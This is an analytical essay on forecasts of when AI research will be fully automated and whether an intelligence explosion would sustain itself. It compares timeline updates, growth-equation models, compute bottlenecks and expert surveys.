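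He argues that employees can overestimate the speed-up without distorting the trend, as long as they always overestimate it by about the same amount. This is true if they exaggerate the benefit by a constant factor, but not if their enthusiasm grows with each new model. Developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had helped when it had slowed them down, which shows how unreliable such impressions can be.

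The full model can use time horizons, coding speed-up or company revenue to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. The forecasters were surprised that all three gave similar dates, and took this as a somewhat encouraging sign. This is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts, because the rest of the model stays the same whichever measure they use.

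Each forecaster then weighted the methods and made a final judgement, on the assumption that companies would go as fast as was technically feasible.

| Forecaster | 10% chance of an automated coder by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

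These three forecasters work together, use the same model and have seen the same evidence. Their early dates are within five months of each other and their medians within about two years, but their late dates are 40 years apart. Forecasters can use a trend to work out when something will happen if growth continues. But their late dates depend on how likely they think growth is to stop and how long it would take to restart, which they can't work out from the trend.

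### How one team's dates moved

Kokotajlo's forecasts moved later in 2025 and then much earlier in 2026. The team changed its main milestone twice, so the dates don't all refer to the same event. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can.

| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
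| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | during 2027 |

Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 when the group started writing *AI 2027*, but it had moved to 2028 by the time they finished, and the other authors' medians were later still. The published scenario was therefore earlier than his median. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year. When a forecast has a long right tail, the most likely year is usually earlier than the median.

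In December, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast to later dates, mostly because of its new model. It reported that the new model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one had, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. This change in the team's view of how research works didn't require any disappointing results from AI.

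By April the dates were getting earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median more than a year earlier, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The team now estimated that the time horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, and in their model a faster trend makes the automated coder arrive sooner. They moved the dates earlier even though *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had found in February that measurable progress was running at only about 65% of the scenario's pace.

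The August update introduced the methods based on speed-up and revenue. The team said its forecasts were only slightly earlier overall and that it was somewhat more confident in them.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's November assessment of Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

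Making progress 1.7 times as fast is much harder than making each researcher 1.7 times as productive. In Kwa's first equation, with α at 0.2, that speedup would require about 14 times as much effective labour, so AI would have to do about 93% of research tasks. Even at the top of his range for α, AI would have to do about 78%. Kwa had assumed 25% to 50% for January 2026. Either automation advanced very quickly during the year, extra labour helps more than he assumed, or the estimate of 1.7 is too high.

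### Six ways to reach 2027 or 2028

Lifland and colleagues checked their new forecast with several simpler methods. Most of them extend a line in the same way as the calculations above:

- the recent improvement in AI's research taste, which gives July or September 2027;
- the share of research tasks at each level of automation at Anthropic, which gives late 2027;
- the extra speed-up that comes with each point on a capabilities index, which gives July or December 2027, depending on how much AI was already helping a year earlier;
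- the speed-up that staff report in their own work, which gives mid-2028.

A fifth method, a small model by the researcher Tom Davidson, gives superintelligence in about a year if software improvements alone can keep progress accelerating. The superhuman researcher would then come in 2027. Whether software improvements alone can do this is disputed.

The sixth method uses the full AI Futures Model. The team ran it with its existing parameters and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate for November 2026. In those futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates became later, because most of the futures that matched in November had a larger speed-up than that in May.

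This filtering is a sensible way to learn from new evidence if the model is roughly right. But the evidence was very unlikely under the model, so the remaining futures were a small and unusual group. Their parameters may have matched the observed speed-up for the wrong reasons, in which case their predictions for 2027 would be of little use to a forecaster. Lifland and colleagues tried to find out what had gone wrong with the model but couldn't reach a strong conclusion.

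The other methods don't provide much independent support either. Several rely on Anthropic's data or its employees' impressions, and they extend changes over a year or less. METR's plausible range for the rise in Anthropic's pace is also wide, from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, as METR guessed, the pace without AI would have risen by a factor of 1.06 at the low end and 1.4 at the high end. Dividing 1.3 by 1.06 and 3 by 1.4 puts AI's contribution between 1.2 and 2.1. The lower figure would remove much of the reason for changing the forecast.

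A small difference in a past value can also move the forecast date by more than a year. If AI's speed-up rose from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November, the benefit (the speed-up minus 1) doubled every 3.3 months, and at that rate the speed-up would reach 10 about a year later. If the speed-up was already 1.4 in May, the benefit doubled every 7.4 months, and reaching 10 would take more than two years. Anthropic hasn't published the data that might show which history is correct.

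Mowshowitz agrees that the evidence points to earlier dates but thinks some forecasters are overreacting. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also argues that much of the sudden change in November came from people catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying about their internal progress. If so, a forecaster who had taken those statements seriously should have revised the date months before November, and then revised it less in November.

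## Would improvement sustain itself once humans stepped back?

How fast AI would progress after full automation is a separate question from when full automation would arrive. Better software would supply more and better AI researchers, which would speed up research. But each discovery would also leave harder ones to find, which would slow it down. Progress would accelerate if the first effect were stronger and slow down if the second were.

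Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with a fixed set of chips. At first the chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after it takes 18. Two researchers then need three months for the first of these doublings, and four researchers need four and a half months for the second, so progress slows even though AI does all the work.

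If each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last, the second doubling would take a month and a half, each later one would take three-quarters as long as the one before, and the infinite series would finish within eight months. The pace stays constant when each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, because the number of researchers has doubled too.

### The growth equation

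Economists describe the same contest with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 for technology in general. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI, and Kwa's forecasting model contains a version of it. Leaving out a constant, it is

S′ = L^λ × S^(1 − β)

where S is the efficiency of the software, S′ is its rate of change, and L is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. At 1, twice the effort produces twice the progress, and at lower values some of the effort goes to waste, for example because researchers duplicate each other's work. As in Kwa's model, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

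Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate of software, L^λ ÷ S^β. For this to stay constant, L^λ has to grow as fast as S^β, so software grows λ/β times as fast as effort. This ratio is the returns to research, r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles:

r = λ / β

When AI supplies all the effort on a fixed set of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. L therefore grows in proportion to S, and the growth rate becomes S^(λ − β). Each time S doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ − β), so each doubling takes

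2^(β(1 − r))

times as long as the one before. If r is above 1, the exponent is negative and the doublings get shorter. If r is below 1, they get longer.

Suppose that β is 1 and the first doubling takes six months, which is roughly Forethought's estimate of the current pace.

| | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 | 1 | 1.23 |
| Years to become 8 times as efficient (3 doublings) | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
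| Years to become 1,000 times as efficient (10) | 2.9 | 5 | 15 |
| Years to become a million times as efficient (20) | 3.6 | 10 | 136 |
| Years to become a trillion times as efficient (40) | 3.8 | 20 | 8,900 |

At r = 1.2, all further doublings fit within about four years. At r = 0.7, the 21st doubling alone takes 32 years and the 41st takes about 2,000. The bottom rows show how sensitive the outcome is to r, which nobody knows to within a factor of two. They are not forecasts, because no set of chips can do unlimited work, so physical limits would end either series. The top rows show why it would be hard to tell early which path AI was on. After three doublings, the fast path is only about seven months ahead of the slow one.

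The value of r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but the size of the change also depends on β. Forethought sets λ to 1 instead of β. At r = 0.7, each doubling would then take 35% longer than the last, and the 21st would take 190 years instead of 32.

The starting speed also matters. With human researchers, software efficiency doubles in six months, and Forethought's rough guess is that a huge AI workforce would cut that to a month or two. If the first doubling took one month and each later one took 35% longer, software would still become about 30 times as efficient in just under a year. Progress could therefore look explosive for the first year even though it was already slowing.

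### What is the value of r?

Researchers can estimate r before full automation, because the equation is the same whoever does the research. They can divide the past growth rate of software efficiency by the past growth rate of research effort. Forethought collected estimates that Epoch AI had made this way in several fields.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
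| Reinforcement learning (amount of data needed) | 1.6 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |

Forethought considers computer vision the most relevant of these, but even that estimate has a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4, so the true value could be above or below 1. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers, which ignores changes in their ability and equipment. It also measured how much compute was needed to train a system, while the number of AI researchers that fit on a set of chips depends on how much compute is needed to run one.

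Forethought then adjusts the estimates upwards. Improvements in fine-tuning and surrounding software, on top of those in training, might as much as double r, and new abilities that efficiency figures don't capture might double it again. This brings its best guess to between 1 and 4. It then roughly halves this, to between 0.5 and 2, because all the data come from years when researchers had increasing computing power, which may have made their discoveries possible.

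The conclusion depends on the upward adjustments, which are judgements rather than measurements. Halving the vision estimate of 1.4 without first raising it would give 0.7, which puts AI on the slow path. Forethought thinks an explosion driven by software alone is "at least decently likely" on fixed hardware, but says that nobody can be confident either way.

Even a high r would eventually fall, and it would reach zero at the physical limit of what a set of chips can do. Forethought sees no reason why that limit should be just above human ability. It notes that training the first fully automated researchers will probably take far more computation than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests plenty of room for improvement.

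### Can more researchers replace more experiments?

AI research uses computing power for experiments, so if the hardware stayed fixed, a large number of AI systems doing research would have to share the same chips. Experiments already take up most of the research computing power at leading companies. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing power went to experiments in 2024 and 10% to final training runs.

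How much this would slow things down depends on how well thinking can replace testing. Economists often use a formula with a constant elasticity of substitution. With equal weights, it is

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where F is effective research effort, K is computing power for experiments, and L is the amount of research labour. The elasticity, σ, equals 1/(1 − ρ). A high σ means that labour and computing power can easily stand in for each other. The table shows how many times effective effort grows if a company adds AI researchers but has no more computing power for experiments.

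| Growth in research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 times | 2.0 | 100 | 2,550 |

If σ is 0.5, effective effort can at most double, even with infinitely many researchers, but if σ is 2, it can grow without limit as researchers are added.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In the basic version of their formula, labour and computing power replace each other easily, but in the version that accounts for the growing size of the leading models, they don't. A company with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many experiments of the old size, but if its models also take ten times as much computing power to train, it can run no more full-size experiments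 than before. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

The disagreement is therefore about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If they can, better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed set of chips can run more experiments every year. Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers might also learn more from the same chips by catching bugs in advance, stopping a run as soon as the result is clear, and studying each result more thoroughly. They could focus on methods that need little computing power, such as better instructions and tools for existing models.

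There is some evidence against this. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, estimated that algorithms for pretraining improved about 2.5-fold a year in the largest models but only 1.5-fold in small ones. Many discoveries may therefore pay off only when there is enough computing power to use them. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula

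capability = T × (the smaller of A and T)

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips.

They also reply that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large models because they expected to have more chips every year. If the supply stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. The past bias towards large models might then be a result of cheap computing power, and would be weak evidence of what research on fixed hardware could find.

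### How short can each cycle get?

The fast path in the table also requires the whole research cycle to keep getting shorter. At r = 1.2, the 21st doubling takes 11 days and the 41st takes less than a day. Within each doubling, the AI system would have to find improvements, test them and put them into its successor. Training a leading model currently takes months.

Forethought expects training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent one. If software becomes 30 times as efficient, a company can use part of the gain to make training three times as fast and the rest to train a model with ten times as much effective compute. Repeating this would make each run shorter than the last.

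*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) concludes that growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the time each round of improvement takes rapidly approaches zero, which makes such growth harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Progress could still be very fast without this, because the paper also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. For example, if every generation took a month but multiplied ability by more than the last one had, progress would keep accelerating while ability stayed finite.

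Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates the strength of the loop from its speed. His measure works like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

reproduction number = χ × a ÷ h

Here, a is how much a small improvement in AI could raise later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment, and h is how much harder the improvement makes further progress. Suppose an improvement could raise productivity by 3%, half of that gain survives, and further progress becomes 1% harder. The reproduction number is then 1.5 (half of 3%, divided by 1%), so each gain leads to a larger one in the next cycle. If the number were below 1, the gains would shrink from cycle to cycle.

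People can still be part of such a loop. If they review the AI's work quickly and well, χ can be high. A fully automated laboratory would have a low χ if its results often failed in the final model. The reproduction number can therefore pass 1 before full automation, or stay below 1 after it.

Adding researchers can't make the gains grow arbitrarily fast. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a half-year cycle, a small lead takes at least ten months to double. With 1.2, it takes almost two years.

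Burtsev simulated several strengths of feedback. Without feedback, AGI took 24 years and superintelligence took 96. Weak feedback, with a reproduction number below 1 throughout, shortened these times to 21 and 74 years. The strongest feedback shortened both to less than five years. In every simulation where the reproduction number rose above 1, it later fell back below 1 because progress got harder near the limits of the current methods. A scientific breakthrough could move those limits and start another burst.

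He chose the strengths for illustration, and nobody has measured them, so these dates aren't forecasts. The weak case still shows that feedback can save decades without ever sustaining itself.

His model also shows why data from one company may not be enough. Suppose two laboratories' own loops each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and each laboratory gains another 0.4 from the other's published methods and tools. The combined number is then 1.1, so the two could sustain their gains together even though neither could alone.

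### Is today's loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues made the most careful attempt to put real numbers into such a condition. In September 2026, they tentatively concluded that the loop was not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it seemed to be getting stronger. An acceleration requires that

r × (research effort added per point) × (points added by better software) > 1

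where the points are those of Epoch AI's capabilities index. They put r at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. They put the last number at 6.5, which means that doubling the software's efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Each point must therefore add more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, to research effort. The gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 was one point, so switching to the newer model would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

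Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much a point adds in practice from the 16-point rise between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. They assumed that AI had given engineers no measurable help at the start. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain in productivity, which comes to about 9% a point when spread over 16 points. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also describes what people get done, and labour is only part of research effort.

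The 15% threshold is no firmer than the 9% one, because it depends on how fast software has been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list widely differing estimates of that rate. The table shows how the threshold changes across these estimates, assuming research effort still triples each year.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | r | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
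| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

The tenfold estimate comes from Anson Ho of Epoch AI. If he is right, 9% would already be enough. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and software is not improving any faster, r is lower and the threshold is higher.

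These results are compatible with Forethought's because the two analyses describe different situations. Cunningham and colleagues measure a loop in which people still do much of the research, so better software adds relatively little to the total effort. Forethought's analysis starts after people have stopped doing the research, when doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. That is just enough to satisfy the condition when r is 1 and experiments aren't a bottleneck. Automating the research could therefore make a loop that is too weak today strong enough to sustain itself.

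Cunningham and colleagues also describe how an acceleration could start and then stop if AI improves only some parts of the training process. If two parts each account for half the cost and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by about half, and further work on that part can save little more. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can't become more than twice as fast. The researchers expect these short accelerations mainly in work that is easy to check.

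### Naam's argument that the loop is far too weak

Naam (2026) was more sceptical, estimating in September in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. His chart of the loop's strength draws on Cunningham and colleagues' model, but their own rough figures, 9% and 15%, imply that it would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger.

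If the threshold is 15% and the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak, each point adds only 1.5% to 3% to research effort. Over 16 points, AI would have multiplied research effort by 1.3 to 1.6 so far, not by 4. The factor of 4 comes from a staff survey, so the true figure could quite possibly be within Naam's range.

According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a November summary of the debate, Naam's case also rests on the observations that AI can automate only short pieces of research, that each gain in ability produces a smaller speed-up, that progress needs exponentially more money and chips, and that there was no sign of acceleration. Garicano and Imas similarly found that each unit of progress costs more than the last, and their model suggests that ideas in AI are getting harder to find.

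Improvement could sustain itself even if each doubling takes more research than the last. In the example with r at 1.2, each doubling takes about three-quarters more research, yet progress accelerates because the number of researchers doubles. Sceptics have to show that the research needed grows faster than the supply of AI researchers, and a chart of spending by companies that still depend on people can't show this directly.

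In his follow-up essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that running more agents at once mostly helps companies solve many problems sooner. It helps much less with harder problems, where the gains shrink quickly and may stop altogether. In the growth equation, this would mean a low λ. *Lossy self-improvement* similarly predicts that waste and repetition will increase as companies add agents and computing power.

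An experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe supports this. Agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which people compete publicly. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People's improvements cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and their returns held up much better as spending rose.

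This is good evidence against assuming that a million copies of a current model would equal a million good researchers. It is weaker evidence about a whole laboratory, where agents could work on thousands of separate problems, or about future models with more varied ideas. The historical estimates of r already include duplication among human researchers, so the sceptical case holds only if AI copies duplicate each other's work *more* than people do. That is plausible for copies of the same model but hasn't been shown for research as a whole.

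According to the November summary, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel draws the opposite lesson from mathematics. AI models failed at four-digit addition in 2023 but have since solved problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve, and he argues that AI research rewards the same combination of persistence and broad skill. The comparison is strongest for the parts of AI research that a program can check, as it can check a formal proof.

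Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that better data are needed. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, says he is agnostic because the argument rests on so many assumptions.

### What would METR's later data change?

METR's November assessment of Anthropic came after these estimates. It weakens Naam's claim that there was no sign of acceleration and provides an alternative to the staff survey behind the 9%. METR's figures imply that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. If research effort grew by the same factor over the 16 points, each point added about 3%, which is a fifth of the threshold and matches the optimistic end of Naam's range. AI could therefore account for most of a doubling in a company's pace while the loop was still much too weak to sustain itself.

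This rough figure could easily be too low. If λ is 0.5 instead of 1, effort must have grown almost threefold to make progress 1.7 times as fast, which gives 7% per point. Capability also rises because companies use more computing power for training, which AI research on software doesn't speed up, so software progress must have sped up by more than 1.7 times. If most of AI's help came with the latest models, the return on each new point is higher than the average over the 16. Together, these corrections could push the figure past 15%.

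The assessment is much weaker evidence about r or σ on fixed hardware, because Anthropic's supply of chips was growing. *Iron Makes Iron* reports that some sceptics attribute the company's progress to spending on computing power, which has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. METR ruled out only training compute as the cause, so chips for experiments could still have contributed. Its forecast of no significant bottleneck is also about a company that expects to keep buying chips.

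Companies could test the bottleneck more directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, using AI systems in place of human researchers to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with only their researchers doubled, only their chips doubled, or both doubled. If doubling only the researchers produced nearly as much progress as doubling both, a shortage of chips would be unlikely to stop the loop soon. If it produced almost no extra progress, automating the researchers would not be enough to sustain the loop.

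## What dates do experts and forecasters give, and why do they differ?

Many forecasters estimate a probability without a formal model, by looking at trends and weighing the arguments about bottlenecks and feedback loops. Their medians range from before 2029 to 2116. But they were predicting different events under different assumptions about the world, and the evidence changed quickly while they were making their forecasts.

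### Who forecasts what

Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave one of the nearest dates, speaking only for himself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as giving "maybe a 1/3 chance" to superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. He had changed his mind after being surprised by how well AI now does research tasks in computer science and mathematics, and by the data from Anthropic and METR on Anthropic's pace.

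In the lecture series *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) expects AI to start automating AI research the way it has already automated mathematics. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argued that AI brought more advances in mathematics in October than the previous decade had. He granted that machine learning is messier than mathematics and more limited by computing power, but it also attracts much more money and attention.

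Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him, had also changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would probably have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Later in November he hosted a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), in which both gave a probability for the same event by the same date.

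The other forecasts in the table predate METR's November report. Ryan Greenblatt's forecasts come from the early 2026 Redwood Research essay on easily checked software tasks, which also gives Ajeya Cotra's median. The Decoder reported Jack Clark's in *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (May 2026). Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, gave his in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. The Forecasting Research Institute published its expert panel's answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Metaculus, which combines its users' predictions, listed its dates in July. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, reports AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers.

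| Forecaster and date | Event | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, Nov 2026 | AI much better than people at almost everything | About 1/3 within a year | Development does not slow |
| Patel, Nov 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly 2027 | None stated |
| Kokotajlo, Nov 2026 | An intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any expert | Over 50% before 2029 | None stated |
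| Erdil, Nov 2026 | The same event | About 20% before 2029 | None stated |
| Erdil, Nov 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | None stated |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI builds its own successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 | None stated |
| Greenblatt, early 2026 | Parity: a leading AI company would rather lose its researchers and programmers than return to 2020-era AI | 30% by the end of 2028, median early 2031 | Mostly ignores aggressive policies to slow AI |
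| Greenblatt, early 2026 | Full automation of AI research: losing those people would slow it by only about 5% | About 26% by the end of 2028 | The same |
| Cotra, early 2026 | Parity | Median early 2030 | None stated |
| Alexander, by mid-2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | None stated |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, which passes a set of tests including an old video game | August 2028 | None |
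| Metaculus, July 2026 | The first general AI, which must also be able to assemble a model car | October 2032 | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 | It happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Median 2047 | Science continues undisrupted |
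| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | Median 2116 | The same |

Some of the forecasts in the table are not independent of each other. Astral Codex Ten explains that Alexander mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, whose executive director is Kokotajlo, and that he leans towards Eli Lifland's later dates. Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, another co-author of *AI 2027*, for working with him on much of his essay. Christiano and Patel both rely on METR's assessment of Anthropic, so if METR overestimated the acceleration, both their dates are probably too early.

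### What researchers say in interviews

Interviews can show the reasoning behind a forecast, which a probability alone does not. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers about automating their own work. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked for non-profits.

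The interviewers found seven participants through their papers, eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and recommendations from earlier interviewees. About one in seven of the 182 people invited took part, and those who take the subject seriously were probably more likely to accept. The results therefore show what AI researchers disagree about, but not what share of them holds any given view.

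The participants largely agreed on how AI would progress. Seventeen described AI first speeding up programming, then working more independently, and eventually making scientific discoveries. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part was checking ideas, because AI can already produce plenty of them but can't reliably pick out the good ones.

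Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path of gradual improvements, while academics had more varied views and several expected major obstacles. One PhD student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change the field's direction, partly because nobody can recognise such ideas in advance. The same student expected AI to find much more efficient ways of pretraining within one or two years, so this person's survey answers could suggest fast or slow progress depending on the event in the question.

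Participants offered several explanations for the split. People at AI companies said their leaders encouraged them to discuss self-improving AI, and that they had seen earlier objections to rapid progress turn out to be wrong. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism and where people remember decades of unfulfilled promises about AI. One said anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Others pointed out that believers tend to leave universities for AI companies, and that companies that depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate.

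Culture could explain both the academics' doubts and the companies' confidence, so it doesn't show who is right. METR dates the acceleration at Anthropic from October 2025, just after the interviews ended, which gives a little support to the view that gradual improvements would be enough. But METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, so its finding does little to answer the student's doubt about new ideas.

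The size of the split is also uncertain, because Severin Field alone identified the themes in the transcripts, and Anthropic's model Claude sorted participants into the categories that Field and colleagues used in their charts.

### Two questions, 69 years apart

AI Impacts' survey shows how much a forecast can depend on wording. Its 2,778 respondents had all published at leading AI venues. Some estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines would be able to do so in every occupation. The median answer was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

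An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so if machines could do every task better than people, they could also do every occupation, or would be close to it. The date for occupations should be about the same as the date for tasks, or earlier. Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote that they didn't know what caused the gap. Perhaps "every occupation" makes people think of particular jobs, such as surgery, and one job that seems very hard to automate is enough to make their forecast later. "Every task" is more abstract and may not lead them to look for exceptions in the same way.

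The previous survey, in 2022, also found a gap, with medians of 2060 and 2164. Both dates had moved earlier by 2023, but they were still decades apart.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer survey also asked about occupations, and its experts gave a median of 2050. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, gave 2047. The experts' median isn't directly comparable with the 2116 median from 2023, because the new question leaves out mainly physical jobs and assumes that the event happens before 2100, which rules out a median as late as 2116.

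The condition also makes the date earlier than it would otherwise be. The experts' median probability that this kind of AI would exist before 2100 was 80%. If half of that probability falls before 2050, the unconditional chance that it exists by 2050 is only about 40%, and that chance must reach 50% later. This calculation is approximate because medians from different questions don't combine exactly.

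### How much do different events explain?

The clearest evidence comes from people who forecast several events in one conversation. *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces GPT-6 Astra's summary of a podcast in which Patel asked three researchers the same questions. The table gives their answers in years from the interview.

| Event | John Schulman | Beren Millidge | Charlie O'Neill |
|---|---|---|---|
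| AI can do a month of ordinary office work remotely | About 1, though unevenly | About 3 | 1 to 2 |
| AI makes AI researchers ten times as productive | About 2 | Finds 2 plausible | 5 to 10 |
| AI surpasses top experts in all computer-based work | 3 to 4 | About 5 in the fields AI companies focus on | 5 to 10 |

O'Neill expects AI to automate office work sooner than Millidge does, but he expects a tenfold gain in research productivity much later, because he thinks AI will struggle to absorb information and decide which experiment to run next. These three forecasters therefore can't be ranked from earliest to latest overall.

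Different definitions explain part of the gap between Alexander's 2034 and the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050. Alexander's date is for AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, while the experts' date is for AI that outperforms strong professionals in all of them. Alexander's median estimate is that it will take four more years to reach a more comparable milestone, AI smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields.

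His median for the later event is probably later than 2038, the date reached by adding four years to 2034. Greenblatt explains why in the Redwood Research essay. Suppose two milestones happen in sequence, and each takes two years with 60% probability or 20 years with 40% probability. The median wait for each is two years, so the medians add up to four. But both waits are short only 36% of the time, so the median time to the second milestone is 22 years.

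Alexander's estimates imply a median in the early 2040s for AI smarter than the top geniuses if the two waits in his forecast are independent, or closer to 2038 if AI that arrives early also improves quickly. The stricter event therefore accounts for a quarter to a half of the 16 years.

Different definitions explain almost none of the gap between Clark's and Greenblatt's forecasts. Clark gives a 60% chance that AI will build its successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Greenblatt gives about a 26% chance that AI research will be fully automated by the same date. His milestone is, if anything, slightly easier to reach, because it allows for losing the human researchers to slow progress a little.

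### Do insiders know more?

Clark works at Anthropic and Greenblatt doesn't, so Clark may have seen evidence that Greenblatt hasn't. Lambert argues instead that people inside AI companies are so worried because the companies and San Francisco's competitive AI scene amplify any concern about AI. Staff at the companies were already anxious about the pace of progress a year earlier, and they now see thousands of agents doing fairly productive work around them. Lambert recalls that the main risks people warned about in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when predicted.

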